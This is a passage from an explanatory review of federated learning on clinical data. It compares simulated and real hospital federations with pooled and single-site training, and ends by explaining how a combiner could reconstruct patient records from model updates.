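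*A Comprehensive View of Personalized Federated Learning on Heterogeneous Clinical Datasets* (Tavakoli, Emerson and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes two ways to compare federated models with single-site models. The first tests each hospital's model on patients from every hospital, which measures how well it works elsewhere. The second tests it only on that hospital's own patients, which shows how much the hospital would gain by joining the federation. That gain can be much smaller than the difference found in the first comparison.

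### The 2017 experiments

McMahan and colleagues divided 60,000 images of handwritten digits among 100 simulated participants, ten of which trained in each round. In one version they shuffled the images first. In the other they sorted the images by digit, cut them into 200 blocks and gave each participant two, so most participants had images of only two digits. They counted the rounds a convolutional network (the standard type for images) needed to reach 99% accuracy.

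| Local training per round | Local steps | Rounds, shuffled digits | Rounds, sorted digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| One full-batch step | 1 | 626 | 483 |
| 5 epochs, full batch | 5 | 179 | 1,000 |
| 1 epoch, batches of 50 | 12 | 65 | 600 |
| 5 epochs, batches of 10 | 300 | 20 | 229 |
| 20 epochs, batches of 10 | 1,200 | 18 | 173 |

With five epochs and batches of ten, local training cut the number of rounds 31-fold on shuffled digits but only about twofold on sorted ones. On sorted digits, a few local steps were worse than one, but many were better. Karimireddy and colleagues, however, found that extra epochs slowed logistic regression on sorted characters. The counts are relative to FedSGD, the first row of the table, rather than pooled training, so they measure communication saved but not lost quality.

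McMahan and colleagues compared federated and pooled training on small colour photographs, which they divided at random among 100 participants. Pooled training reached 86% accuracy after 197,500 steps, and federated averaging reached 85% after 2,000 rounds.

The researchers also trained a network to predict the next character in Shakespeare's plays, treating each of 1,146 speaking roles as a participant. With very many local epochs per round, training could stall or diverge, although the digit network showed no significant slowdown in a similar test. They suggested reducing local training in the later rounds. Training took 41 rounds with the natural, uneven division by role, compared with 192 for a shuffled division at the same settings. They guessed that this was because a few roles have a lot of text, which makes long local training more useful.

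### Brain tumours from ten institutions

The best-known medical simulation, reported in *Federated learning in medicine* (Sheller, Edwards and colleagues, 2020), used MRI scans of 210 patients with high-grade brain tumours from BraTS, a public collection. It assigned each patient's scans to the institution that had contributed them. The ten institutions had 88, 34, 22, 15, 14, 12, 8, 8, 5 and 4 patients. Each institution trained the network for one epoch per round to outline all the tissue affected by the tumour.

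The researchers also tried two ways of passing a single model from hospital to hospital. In the simpler one, each hospital trains the model once, until it stops improving, and then hands it on. In the cyclic one, each hospital trains the model for a single epoch at a time, and the model goes round many times. The table gives the average Dice scores on 55 other BraTS patients and on patients from two hospitals that contributed no training data.

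| Training method | Other BraTS patients | Washington University | MD Anderson |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled | 0.863 | 0.782 | 0.828 |
| Federated averaging | 0.858 | 0.771 | 0.820 |
| Cyclic passing, best version kept | 0.855 | 0.775 | 0.820 |
| Passing once, smallest hospital first | 0.833 | 0.751 | 0.781 |
| Largest institution alone | 0.826 | 0.731 | 0.773 |
| Average institution alone | 0.732 | 0.666 | 0.705 |

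Federated averaging reached about 99% of the pooled model's quality on all three sets of patients, but took 2.26 times as many epochs. Moving to an unfamiliar hospital reduced quality far more than federating did. Even the pooled model lost 0.08 at Washington University.

The measured benefit of joining the federation depends on the comparison model and the test patients. On the other BraTS patients, the federated model scored 0.126 higher than the average institution's model but only 0.032 higher than the largest institution's. On each institution's own held-out patients, it scored on average only 2.6% higher than the model that institution had trained alone.

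Cyclic passing scored almost as well as federated averaging, and slightly better at Washington University. But each hospital's training partly overwrites what the model learned elsewhere, so the model's quality rises and falls as it circulates. To get the score in the table, each hospital had to save its best version of the model, then test every hospital's saved version at the end. Choosing one of the saved versions at random gave 0.840 on the other BraTS patients.

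This was a fairly easy test for federated averaging. Averaging after every epoch leaves little time for client drift, and one institution held 42% of the patients. Sheller and colleagues caution that averaging once per epoch may not be often enough for health records or genomic data, which may vary more between institutions. On the other hand, they chose the learning rate using pooled training and did not tune it for the federation.

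### Seven medical datasets

Results on a wider range of medical tasks were less encouraging. *FLamby* (Ogier du Terrail, Ayed and colleagues, 2022) assembled seven public datasets, each of which could be split by hospital, region or scanner into two to six sites. It compared federated averaging and several variants with pooled and single-site training.

Federated training matched pooled training on two of the seven tasks, predicting heart disease and breast cancer survival. Both use simple linear models on tables of patient data. For outlining kidney tumours and classifying skin lesions, some federated methods beat single-site training, but none matched pooled training. For biopsy slides, lung nodules and brain scans, the paper's text reports no sign of benefit from collaborating, but according to the caption of its results chart, federated methods improved on single-site training there too.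 Several methods failed to converge on the lung nodules and had a Dice score of zero, but the researchers ran that experiment only once.

The training budget may explain part of the gap. Ogier du Terrail and colleagues gave the federated methods roughly as many passes through the data as pooled training needed, and acknowledge that this may have affected convergence. In the brain tumour study, federated averaging needed more than twice as many passes as pooled training. Ogier du Terrail and colleagues also tested the model from the last round, which is not always the best one. Tavakoli and colleagues reran three of the datasets, kept the model that did best on separate validation records, and reported marked improvements for many of the federated methods. The original scores are therefore a poor guide to what federated averaging can achieve.

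### Whether the theoretical corrections help

SCAFFOLD can beat plain federated averaging on medical records, but the gain is small and depends on careful tuning. The best evidence comes from Tertulino, Alencar and Almeida (2026), in *Protocol Choices Matter More Than the Aggregation Algorithm*, who compared seven averaging rules at predicting which patients would die in hospital. They built one federation from 49 American hospitals with about 100,000 stays, and another from 12 care units of a single Boston hospital. They repeated each main comparison with ten random splits of the patients. These are the average AUCs for the most relevant methods:

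| Method | 49 hospitals | 12 care units |
|---|---|---|
| Federated averaging | 0.813 | 0.874 |
| Federated averaging, same local optimiser as SCAFFOLD | 0.816 | 0.878 |
| FedProx | 0.815 | 0.877 |
| SCAFFOLD | 0.819 | 0.886 |
| Pooled training | 0.818 | 0.888 |

SCAFFOLD came first among the averaging rules in every split and matched pooled training across the 49 hospitals. Its lead over standard federated averaging there was only 0.006, or about six more correctly ranked pairs of patients in every 1,000. SCAFFOLD used plain gradient descent with a tuned learning rate, while standard federated averaging used Adam, an optimiser that rescales each weight's steps according to its recent gradients. Giving federated averaging the same tuned gradient descent (second row) closed about two-fifths of the gap, so SCAFFOLD's drift correction accounts for the rest.

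The choice of which round to report could affect the results more than the averaging rule. In the care-unit federation, where the emergency department had 79% of the stays, plain averaging peaked after about seven rounds and then got worse. Reporting its last round instead of its best would have lowered its AUC by 0.084, seven times SCAFFOLD's lead. Among the 49 hospitals, where none had more than 5.5% of the stays, the choice of round made almost no difference.

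SCAFFOLD is also easier to misuse. Tertulino and colleagues found that it collapsed within three rounds in the care-unit federation when they combined it with Adam, because Adam's rescaling turns the correction into a constant push in one direction. *OmniMed-FL* (2026) reports a similar failure with a closely related optimiser on five very different simulated sites. On F1, a measure of classification quality from 0 to 1, SCAFFOLD scored 0.07, compared with 0.66 for plain averaging and 0.30 for single-site training. FedProx scored 0.74, but with only two runs per method, its lead over plain averaging could be due to chance.

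*Med-MMFL* (2026), a benchmark of six federated methods, found that none was best overall. FedProx came first in 7 of 16 settings, mainly where the sites' data differed, while SCAFFOLD and plain averaging did best mostly on evenly mixed data. This is hard to reconcile with SCAFFOLD's consistent lead in the mortality study. Tuning might explain some of the disagreement, since it raised SCAFFOLD's AUC by 0.023 over the default settings across the 49 hospitals, more than the gap between the best and worst of the seven rules.

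Neither the seven-dataset benchmark nor the mortality study tested FedNova, which corrects for unequal numbers of local steps. It would have been relevant to the 49 hospitals, which all trained for three epochs per round but had between 808 and 5,499 stays each.

*Towards fair decentralized benchmarking of healthcare AI algorithms* (Zenk, Baid and colleagues, 2025) describes the 2022 Federated Tumor Segmentation (FeTS) challenge, in which seven teams designed averaging methods for the same tumour-outlining network. The organisers retrained every entry on scans from 1,251 patients divided among 29 simulated sites, then tested it on scans from 570 other patients. To make the simulation more realistic, they stopped each run after a week of simulated time, which they based on timings from the 71-site brain tumour federation.

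Six of the seven teams kept a weighted average but based the weights on more than patient numbers, for example by including how far a site's model was from the average. The seventh used a different kind of method and came last. Several teams trained at only some of the sites in each round, which saved time without reducing accuracy. The winning team used only the six largest sites. That worked well in a contest where speed made up a third of the ranking, but a small hospital would have little reason to join a federation that never trained on its patients.

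The published ranking includes neither plain federated averaging nor pooled training, so readers cannot tell from it how much any of the new rules improved on either. In some teams' own experiments, adaptive weights beat plain averaging, but no single method stood out. One entry in the 2021 contest passed the model from site to site and did consistently worse than the averaging methods.

### Keeping batch normalisation local

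Another remedy for heterogeneous data is to leave part of the network out of the average, most obviously the batch normalisation layers, because the signal statistics they store depend heavily on the scanner. Suppose a signal averages 40 at one hospital and 100 at another of equal size. Averaging these layers would give both hospitals a mean of 70. Subtracting 70 centres the first hospital's signal at −30 and the second's at +30, although both were centred at zero during local training.

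FedBN averages most of the network's weights as usual but lets each hospital keep its own batch normalisation layers, which can correct for differences in scan brightness or contrast. The combiner never receives these layers' statistics, which removes one direct source of information about the local data. However, the hospitals no longer have identical models, and a hospital outside the federation must estimate the missing statistics from its own scans before it can use the network. The local layers also cannot correct for differences in how radiologists draw tumour borders.

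The evidence for this approach on medical data is mostly indirect. Ogier du Terrail and colleagues excluded methods that give each hospital its own model from their main benchmark. Tavakoli and colleagues tested several, including one that shares most of the network but keeps the final classifying layer local. These methods generally beat those with a single shared model, and in most settings they also beat pooled training. They could do this because they adapted to each hospital, while the pooled baseline used one model for all of them.

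A separate part of the FeTS challenge tested 41 models, all trained on pooled data, at 32 institutions. Only one was designed to handle differences between hospitals, by adjusting its batch normalisation statistics to the scans it was tested on. It ranked ninth, but the models differed in too many other ways to tell whether the adjustment helped.

### Sharing synthetic scans instead

Hospitals could also avoid repeated averaging by sharing generators of artificial scans. Truong, Bangalore Yogananda and colleagues (2025), in *Categorical and phenotypic image synthetic learning as an alternative to federated learning*, trained an image generator at each of three simulated sites on real brain tumour scans from a total of 1,014 patients. Each site sent its generator to a central server once. The server used the generators to produce artificial scans with tumour outlines, discarded those too similar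 to one another, and trained an ordinary classifier on the remaining 4,614.

The classifier had to detect a mutation in a gene called IDH, which helps doctors identify the type of tumour. On 1,477 patients from other sources, its accuracy was 95.5% when trained on synthetic scans, compared with 95.8% for federated averaging and 96.2% for pooled training. Always answering "no mutation" would have scored 84%. The differences in accuracy from pooled training were not statistically significant, but the synthetic method's AUC was somewhat lower, at 0.966 against 0.980 for federated averaging and 0.979 for pooled training. On the harder task of telling two types of mutated tumour apart, synthetic scans and federated averaging both reached 75.2%, and pooled training 76.2%.

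Synthetic scans therefore performed nearly as well here, with one transfer per hospital instead of 100 rounds. Hospitals must still trust the central server, because each generator is a network trained on patients' scans. Truong and colleagues tried to identify which real patients had been in the training data by measuring similarity to the synthetic scans, and did no better than chance. That test covered only one attack on the generators' output, and someone running the server would also have the generators' weights.

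### What simulations leave out

Simulations mostly use data that somebody has already cleaned. In the brain tumour study, the public collection's organisers had aligned the scans to a common template, resampled them to the same resolution and removed the skull from the images. The annotators had also followed a shared protocol. Labels from real hospitals can be much worse. After the FeTS evaluation at 32 institutions, an organiser inspected 1,201 test cases and found major annotation errors in 125, including empty outlines and duplicate scans.

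The splits can also be artificial. Sinhal, Sinhal and Sinhal (2026), in *Federated Continual Learning for Privacy-Preserving Hospital Imaging Classification*, created four "sites" by dividing chest X-rays from Stanford Hospital, so the sites' equipment and reporting habits are more alike than those of separate hospitals would be. Splits by hospital of origin are better but can still be selective. Tertulino and colleagues included only hospitals with at least 100 recorded deaths, which excluded 158 of the 207 available. When they added the excluded hospitals back as one combined participant, FedProx overtook SCAFFOLD.

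Most simulations also hold each hospital's data fixed. Sinhal and colleagues point out that real hospitals buy new scanners, change what they label and see diseases become more or less common. They also note that hospitals may not be able to keep old images for retraining.

Simulations also rarely include hospitals going offline. Tertulino and colleagues ran everything on one machine and did not model communication costs or failures. When Zenk and colleagues sent finished models to real institutions, setting up the software took several weeks, and technical problems such as incompatible graphics processors left five institutions able to run only some of the models. Federated training would have required the same machines to keep working over many rounds.

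Finally, in a simulation the same researchers act as all the hospitals and the combiner, so they can use information that a real combiner would not have. Tertulino and colleagues filled in missing laboratory values with medians from all the training records and chose the best round using pooled validation records. A real federation could replace some of these steps by collecting summaries from its members, but each summary discloses more information. Researchers running a simulation also have no reason to withhold records, dispute the average or search an update for information about patients.

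## Federations of real hospitals

A 2024 systematic review, cited by Santos and Keane (2026) in *Federated Learning Authenticity Standard for Healthcare*, found real clinical application in only 5.2% of healthcare studies of federated learning. Most of the others were proofs of concept or simulations on data already gathered in one place.

Counts from narrower fields are higher but harder to interpret. *Federated learning in cancer imaging* (Shi, Li and Cai, 2026) reviewed 68 studies and classed six (8.8%) as real distributed training. *Federated learning for cardiovascular disease prediction*, a review from June 2026, found that nine of 22 studies used real data from several sites. Some of those nine may still have been simulations. *Real-world federated learning for brain imaging scientists* (Denissen, Laton and colleagues, 2026) notes that published methods often leave this unclear.

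Santos and Keane propose a scale from 0 to 5 so that authors have to state what they did. At level 1, researchers split one dataset into artificial hospitals. At level 2, they pool data from several real hospitals and then split it again, as Sheller and colleagues did with the brain tumour scans. At level 3, each hospital keeps its own records and trains on them itself. Santos and Keane consider the gap between levels 2 and 3 largely a matter of agreements and networks, not algorithms. Levels 4 and 5 add standard data formats and automation, up to continuous training inside live hospital systems.

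The scale covers how a model was trained, not whether doctors use it. A model trained on twenty hospitals' own machines may never be used in patient care.

### Gains over training alone

EXAM was the largest real federation in healthcare when *Federated learning for predicting clinical outcomes in patients with COVID-19* (Dayan, Roth and Zhong, 2021) appeared. Twenty institutions on four continents trained the model on 16,148 cases. It uses a chest X-ray, vital signs, laboratory values and age to predict how much oxygen support an emergency patient will need 24 and 72 hours after arrival. The chipmaker NVIDIA organised the study. In *Lessons Learned from Real-World Federated Learning*, Crane and Damasceno confirm that the training ran at separate hospitals and that the data stayed at each institution, and they name the staff who set up the system at their own site, the University of California,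 San Francisco.

The hospitals trained for 200 rounds, with one local epoch per round, but federated only part of the network. The part that processes X-rays was pretrained on another collection of chest images. Dayan and colleagues kept its weights fixed because its batch normalisation layers worked poorly across such different hospitals.

For comparison, each hospital also trained a model on its own records for 200 epochs. The table gives the average AUC for the 24-hour prediction.

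| Test patients | Local models | Shared model |
|---|---|---|
| Each hospital's own | 0.795 | 0.920 |
| All hospitals' | 0.667 | 0.920 |

On average, the shared model did much better than the hospitals' local models, even on each hospital's own patients. This was partly because some local models had little to learn from. The shared model helped markedly at one site that had mostly mild cases and only a few severe ones.

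Dayan and colleagues then tested EXAM at three Massachusetts hospitals that had not taken part in training, where the average AUC was 0.944 at 24 hours and 0.924 at 72 hours. At the largest of the three, the model identified 95% of the patients who would be on a ventilator or dead within 24 hours and correctly ruled out that outcome for 88% of the others. Patients at the three hospitals differed from those at the training sites, but the hospitals shared an ethics board with five of the training hospitals, so this was an easier test than one at an unconnected hospital abroad would have been. At publication no regulator had approved EXAM, and Dayan and colleagues restricted it to research.

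*Federated learning for COVID-19 mortality prediction in a multicentric sample* (Wichmann, Bigoto and Chiavegatto Filho, 2025) shows more clearly which hospitals gain. Wichmann and colleagues used 22 routine measurements, such as age, blood pressure and blood counts, to predict deaths among 17,022 patients from 21 Brazilian hospitals. They ran five rounds of federated averaging with logistic regression and with a small neural network. They also tried a random forest, in which many decision trees vote. Each hospital built trees on its own data and sent them to the server once.

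Compared with local training, the average AUC rose by 0.060 for the neural network, 0.053 for the random forest and only 0.002 for logistic regression. The clear gains were mostly at hospitals with fewer than 500 patients. The smallest hospital, with 86 patients, gained 0.35 with the neural network, but only about 17 of those patients were in its test set, so the 95% confidence interval is wide (0.06 to 0.62).

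Shared models performed worse than local ones at some hospitals. The neural network's AUC fell by a statistically significant 0.088 at a hospital in Luziânia. At the two largest hospitals, local logistic regression and local neural networks slightly but significantly outperformed the shared versions. For most hospitals, the confidence interval for the difference included zero, so it is unclear whether they gained or lost. A hospital would therefore need to test the shared model on its own patients before replacing a local one, which Wichmann and colleagues also recommend.

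This federation may not have run on separate hospital machines. Wichmann and colleagues describe hospitals sending parameters to a server and mention hospitals' limited computing resources as a constraint. But they chose the number of rounds using validation data on the server, and write that secure communication would probably be needed "in real-world settings". Those two details fit a simulation better than a live network. The study is good evidence about differences between real hospitals, but not about whether they can run a federation.

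### When more data stop helping

The 71-site brain tumour federation is larger than EXAM by number of sites, though not all 71 took part in the training. Pati, Baid and colleagues (2022), in *Federated learning enables big data for rare cancer boundary detection*, used MRI scans from 6,314 patients with glioblastoma, the most common malignant brain tumour in adults:

- 16 sites had contributed 231 cases to a public collection, which supplied the starting model. These sites did not train separately. Their scans joined the federation as one extra participant.
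- 49 sites, with 5,493 cases, trained the model on their own machines.
- 6 sites, with 590 cases, took no part in training and served as a test.

Each round consisted of one local epoch. The combiner was at the University of Pennsylvania. Training stopped after 73 rounds because little had changed after round 42.

The network outlines three overlapping regions. The enhancing tumour is the part that appears bright on a scan after an injection of contrast dye. The tumour core, the part that matters to surgeons, also includes dead tissue. The whole tumour adds the swollen tissue around the core, which matters for radiotherapy. The table compares the final model with the public starting model.

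| Region | Starting model's Dice score at the participating sites | Gain there | Gain at the six unseen sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enhancing tumour | 0.63 | 27% | 15% |
| Tumour core | 0.62 | 33% | 27% |
| Whole tumour | 0.75 | 16% | 16% |

If these are relative gains, as seems likely, the final scores at the participating sites were about 0.80, 0.82 and 0.87. (The paper's abstract gives a 23% gain for the whole tumour, but its results section gives 16%.)

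These gains come from comparing a model trained on thousands of cases with one trained on 231. They show that more data helped and that a federation was able to supply it. They do not show how much an individual hospital gained over training alone, which EXAM measured, or how much the federation lost by not pooling its scans.

Most of the improvement came early. Before the full federation, Pati and colleagues trained a preliminary model on 2,471 cases from 35 sites, including the 16 public ones, and it was significantly better than the starting model. The final model was trained on more than twice as many cases, including those from two of the largest contributors, but it was not significantly better than the preliminary one on scans from unseen sites. Pati and colleagues suggest that each additional case adds less, and that the preliminary model was already within the range of disagreement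 between human experts. If so, the Dice score could not have risen much further, since it measures agreement with an expert's outline.

A much smaller collaboration did nearly as well. The four largest sites, each with more than 200 cases, started from the public model and trained only on their own scans. Pati and colleagues then combined the four models into an ensemble by averaging their outputs for each scan. The ensemble used about a third of the federation's data, and its scores did not differ significantly from the final model's for any region.

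Pati and colleagues conclude that even large sites can benefit from collaboration. That may be true, but this result is weak support for it, because the ensemble was itself a collaboration. The ensemble needed one exchange of finished models instead of 73 rounds, although it takes four times as much computing for every new scan. The four sites were also specialist cancer centres with experienced research groups, and they started from a model already trained on data from 16 other sites. Four ordinary hospitals starting from random weights might have done much worse.

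### Labels that nobody else can inspect

A researcher using a pooled database can open a suspicious scan and look at its label, but in a federation both are on another hospital's computer.

Pati and colleagues found annotation errors by monitoring the shared model's scores during training, but this caught only mistakes large enough to affect the score for the whole federation. They discovered the faulty labels at one hospital, Site 48, after training. The model's scores on that site's validation scans had been low and unstable throughout. Since those scans probably had faulty labels too, the scores may be a poor measure of how well the model outlined tumours there. A small sample of scans shared by the site contained similar errors.

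The federation's overall scores kept rising despite Site 48, and Pati and colleagues describe the method as robust to such problems. However, Site 48 had only 46 cases, less than 1% of the training sites' total, so its influence on the weighted average was tiny. A large hospital with the same errors would have been a harder test. Pati and colleagues say they do not know how much better the model would have been without the faulty data.

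Missing labels were the main difficulty for Tölle, Garthe and colleagues (2025) in *Real world federated learning with a knowledge distilled transformer*. Eight German university hospitals had 8,104 heart CT scans from patients who received a new aortic valve through a catheter. To plan this procedure, doctors measure the position of the valve, the openings of the coronary arteries and a thin wall called the membranous septum, and look for calcium deposits. Only 251 scans had labels for the valve and arteries, 116 for the septum and 118 for calcium.

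The septum and calcium labels came from only three hospitals each, and the researchers reserved one for testing, so the first stage of the eight-hospital federation averaged models from just two hospitals for each of these tasks. Each model trained for 20 rounds, with ten local epochs per round.

In a second stage, the researchers used the federated networks from the first stage to label the unlabelled scans. They then trained a transformer, a type of network that usually needs more data, on these labels at all the hospitals, and adjusted its final layers using the doctors' labels.

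In the table, the first number in each cell is for hospitals whose data trained the model and the second is for other hospitals. Landmark errors are in millimetres and, unlike Dice scores, are better when lower.

| Model | Valve and arteries (mm) | Septum (mm) | Calcium (Dice) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional, local | 3.48 / 4.27 | 3.01 / 4.30 | 0.708 / 0.644 |
| Conventional, federated | 2.91 / 3.75 | 3.27 / 3.75 | 0.495 / 0.391 |
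| Transformer, local | 2.66 / 4.89 | 3.96 / 4.06 | 0.709 / 0.466 |
| Transformer, federated | 3.53 / 3.98 | 3.03 / 3.30 | 0.683 / 0.692 |
| Transformer, federated with machine-made labels | 3.04 / 3.54 | 2.95 / 3.29 | 0.646 / 0.670 |

Federated training reduced the landmark errors at other hospitals for both types of network, but the results at the training hospitals were mixed. The differences between landmark errors were small compared with their spread, which was mostly around 2 mm or more. For calcium, federated training made the conventional network much worse everywhere. It was better only for the transformer, and only at the hospital that had not trained it, although Tölle and colleagues claim that the federated approach was superior for each task. They do not explain why the conventional network got worse. Client drift is a plausible cause, given ten local epochs per round, but nobody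 tested this.

The German group found a way to check some labels without seeing the scans. The hospitals shared the relative positions of their landmarks, which should be similar in every patient. Comparing these positions showed that one site had mixed up the upper and lower points of the septum. This kind of check depends on anatomy that varies little between people, so it would be much less useful for tumours, which can have almost any shape.

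### Comparisons with pooled training

None of the federations described so far compared its model with one trained on the pooled records, so claims that the two are nearly equal in quality still depend on simulations. Pati and colleagues, for example, cite the ten-institution simulation by Sheller and colleagues.

A simpler statistical model can avoid the problem. *An international multi-centre study to develop and validate federated learning-based prognostic models* (Theophanous, Lønne and colleagues, 2026) studied anal cancer, a rare disease, at 16 centres in Europe and Australia. Fourteen centres with 1,428 patients trained the models, and two with 277 patients tested them. The models used Cox regression, which estimates how much each factor, such as age or tumour size, multiplies a patient's risk at any given time. The centres sent coefficients and fitting errors to a central server,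 which combined them and repeated the process until the result met a preset convergence criterion.

Data rules prevented Theophanous and colleagues from comparing their federated algorithm with a pooled Cox regression, but they cite earlier work proving that the two are mathematically equivalent, given a standard approximation for patients whose events happen at the same time. They expect at most small numerical differences in practice. This equivalence doesn't hold for neural networks that take several local steps between averaging rounds, so the study doesn't establish that federated averaging works in general.

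Their comparison with local training used a model from one centre with 210 patients. For survival data, the c-index in the table plays the same role as AUC. It is the probability that the model gives the higher risk to whichever of two patients has the event sooner.

| Outcome at the two test centres | One centre's model | Federated model |
|---|---|---|
| Overall survival | 0.60 | 0.72 |
| Control of the original tumour and nearby tissue | 0.70 | 0.75 |
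| Freedom from distant spread | 0.62 | 0.79 |

The federated model was better on all three outcomes, but a different centre might have produced a stronger or weaker local model. The test set was also small, with only 30 cases of distant spread. The comparison is more convincing because Theophanous and colleagues published their analysis plan in advance, so they could not choose the factors or outcomes after seeing the results.

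Denissen and colleagues used public data, which let them compare federated with pooled training on a real network. They connected computers in Brussels, Greifswald and Prague and put a different public collection of brain scans on each, 1,730 scans in total. The models estimated healthy people's ages from the scans. The federated model was wrong by 6.08 years on average and the pooled model by 7.02 years.

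In earlier runs, before the researchers had matched the training and validation splits, the pooled network did better, so the comparison doesn't establish that federating beats pooling. The ranking evidently depends on details of the experiment, which could account for a difference of about a year. The comparison does show that real machines in three countries can run federated averaging without an obvious loss of quality, at least on a small, clean dataset.

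The same network then trained on 3,276 scans from patients with multiple sclerosis to predict their scores on a test of mental processing speed. Those scans could not leave their hospitals, so there was no comparison with a model trained on pooled data. The average error was 9.19 points. Brussels, with only 96 scans, had the largest error (10.71), and its predictions did not correlate with the true scores to a statistically significant degree. Its small share of the weighted average may be one reason.

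| Federation | Sites that trained | Rounds | Separate hospital machines | Pooled comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dayan and colleagues, COVID-19 oxygen needs | 20 | 200 | Yes | No |
| Pati and colleagues, brain tumours | 49, plus public data | 73 | Yes | No |
| Tölle and colleagues, heart CT | 8 | 20 | Yes | No |
| Wichmann and colleagues, COVID-19 deaths | 21 | 5 | Unclear | No |
| Theophanous and colleagues, anal cancer | 14 | Until convergence | Yes | No, but cite a proof of equivalence |
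| Denissen and colleagues, brain scans | 3 | About 50 | Yes | On public scans only |

### Privacy measures, and what nobody measured

None of these six studies reports a measurement of leakage. None included an attempt to reconstruct a patient's scan from an update, or to infer from the weights whether a particular patient's record was in the training data. Good accuracy at twenty hospitals is therefore not evidence of privacy, and neither is the absence of known incidents, since hospitals cannot detect an honest-but-curious combiner.

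The most common safeguard was an encrypted connection, which EXAM, the brain tumour federation and the German hospitals all used. Encryption stops outsiders from reading the weights on their way to the server, but it does not limit what the server can learn from them. The German hospitals also required passwords, accepted only known network addresses and allowed connections only from inside each clinic. These measures keep intruders out and make it harder for the server to start anything on a hospital's machine unnoticed. Wichmann and colleagues used no explicit encryption and assumed that the hospitals and the server were honest.

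Pati and colleagues ran the averaging inside a protected area of an Intel processor, designed to hide its contents from the server's owner. They considered this protection and encrypted connections sufficient because the sites already trusted one another and had confirmed their identities through personal contact. They also write that privacy needs more detailed research.

Dayan and colleagues tested whether hospitals could send less information. In each round, a hospital ranked the changes to its weights by size and sent only the largest. The model performed about as well when hospitals sent 25% of the changes as when they sent all of them.

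Dayan and colleagues discuss this scheme under the heading of differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much any one record can affect the output, but the scheme provides neither that limit nor any other formal guarantee. It adds no random noise, which they mention only as a possible variation. It withholds the smallest changes, and the rest were enough to train a comparable model, so the shared changes must contain most of what the network learned from the patients. The experiment did not test whether they also reveal anything about individual patients.

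Tölle and colleagues write that they assured privacy guarantees through their second training stage, large datasets and regularisation, which discourages a network from memorising examples. They cite research suggesting that such measures make attacks harder, but this does not guarantee privacy, and they did not test their model against an attack.

Weights were also not the only information to leave the hospitals:

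- The EXAM sites rescaled their patients' measurements using averages and spreads from one American hospital group.
- Pati and colleagues collected 332 of the 590 scans from unseen sites in one place, to make testing easier.
- The German hospitals exchanged the positions of their landmarks.

Each of these had a sensible purpose, and averages reveal far less than scans, but the hospitals in these federations did share more than model weights.

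The EXAM, brain tumour and German heart groups all published their finished models. People outside each consortium can therefore examine the models for traces of the training data, and trust between the member hospitals does not protect against that.

Studies often rely on keeping data local as their only privacy measure, as did 36 of the 68 in Shi and colleagues' review of cancer imaging.

### The work of connecting hospitals

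EXAM shows that a federation can form quickly in an emergency. The organisers recruited institutions between March and May 2020, the hospitals began preparing data in June, and the team completed 140 training runs between August and October. The model was public by the end of October.

Other groups describe slower and more tedious work. In the brain tumour federation, security officers at the participating sites interviewed the organisers and reviewed the software's source code. Training sometimes stopped at every site while the team looked for a fault. In a survey afterwards, 96% of training sites called the detailed data preparation instructions essential.

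In Germany, the hospitals in one federation all bought the same model of computer, but each needed a different installation because of local network rules. Some could not export all their scans from their archives, so part of the data never reached the training program. Denissen and colleagues struggled to get existing federated software working on their network and wrote their own. They connected their computers through a virtual private network, and they point out that a malicious partner could use such a link to move the source data itself.

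Keeping data local also restricts the analysis. Theophanous and colleagues could not plot survival curves for subgroups of patients, and their software lacked advanced methods for filling in missing values. But staff at each centre could check a doubtful entry against the patient's file more easily than they could have with a central database.

Newer projects try to build this infrastructure once and reuse it. Tölle and colleagues plan further studies on the German network, and more hospitals were joining it in 2025. According to ICT&health's *European hospitals test federated cardiology data platform*, from September 2026, the European project DataTools4Heart is testing its platform on real patient records at seven hospitals in the Netherlands, Sweden, the United Kingdom, Italy, Spain, the Czech Republic and Romania. Besides federated training, the platform converts records to common formats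 and extracts information from doctors' notes in several languages. The team has changed its software to catch coding errors earlier and is comparing ways to handle missing data, but it had no results to report when the article appeared.

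## Experiments on what weights reveal to a combiner that follows the rules

None of the six hospital federations measured what its combiner could have learned about patients. Researchers have tested this in simulations instead. They train a network on records they already have, give an attack program only what an honest-but-curious combiner would receive, and compare the program's output with the original records. Some attacks recover a patient's X-ray and others produce only noise, and researchers disagree about which result is more relevant to real hospitals.

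### How an update can contain a patient's record

Suppose a hospital trains a model to predict deaths from age and blood pressure. The model multiplies each measurement by a weight, adds a constant called the bias, and converts the total into a probability. The gradient for the bias is the predicted probability minus the outcome, which is 1 if the patient died and 0 if not. The gradient for each weight is that difference times the patient's measurement.

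The hospital takes one training step on one patient, who was 70, had a blood pressure of 150, and died. The model had predicted a 60% chance of death. The bias gradient is 0.6 − 1 = −0.4, and the weight gradients are −0.4 × 70 = −28 and −0.4 × 150 = −60. Dividing the weight gradients by the bias gradient gives 70 and 150, the patient's exact age and blood pressure. The sign of the bias gradient also reveals the outcome, because it is negative only for patients who died.

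The combiner can do this with the update as well as the gradient. After one step of gradient descent, the update is the gradient multiplied by minus the learning rate, and that factor cancels in the division. The same calculation works for any layer that multiplies its inputs by weights and adds a bias. Parampottupadam, Martínez and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy Leakage in Federated Learning in Radiology Reports*, use it to recover text.

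When a batch contains several patients, the ratio is a blend of their inputs. Suppose the batch also contains a 40-year-old with a blood pressure of 120, who survived after the model had predicted a 20% chance of death. This patient's gradients are 0.2 for the bias and 8 and 24 for the weights. The averages over both patients are −0.1, −10 and −18, so the ratios are 100 and 180, which match neither patient. But a layer with many neurons gives many such blends in different proportions, and if only one patient in the batch activates a particular neuron, that neuron's ratio is again the patient's exact input.

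Taking many local steps usually obscures the record further. Each patient's gradient changes as the weights move, so each step mixes the patients in different proportions, and the update is the sum of these mixtures. Extra steps do not protect a hospital that trains on only one patient, because each step of plain gradient descent adds a multiple of the same measurements, so the ratios are still 70 and 150.

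Most image networks start with a convolutional layer, which applies the same few weights at every position in the image. The ratio for this layer is a blend of small patches of the image, even when the batch contains only one scan. An attacker has to use the other layers as well to recover a whole image.

### Searching for the training images

To recover an image by gradient inversion, an attacker starts with a guess, often random noise, calculates the update it would have produced, and keeps adjusting the guess to bring that update closer to the real one. Very different images can produce nearly the same update, so most attacks also favour guesses that look natural. The combiner has the network's design, the weights it sent out and each hospital's update, which are the main things it needs to try this.

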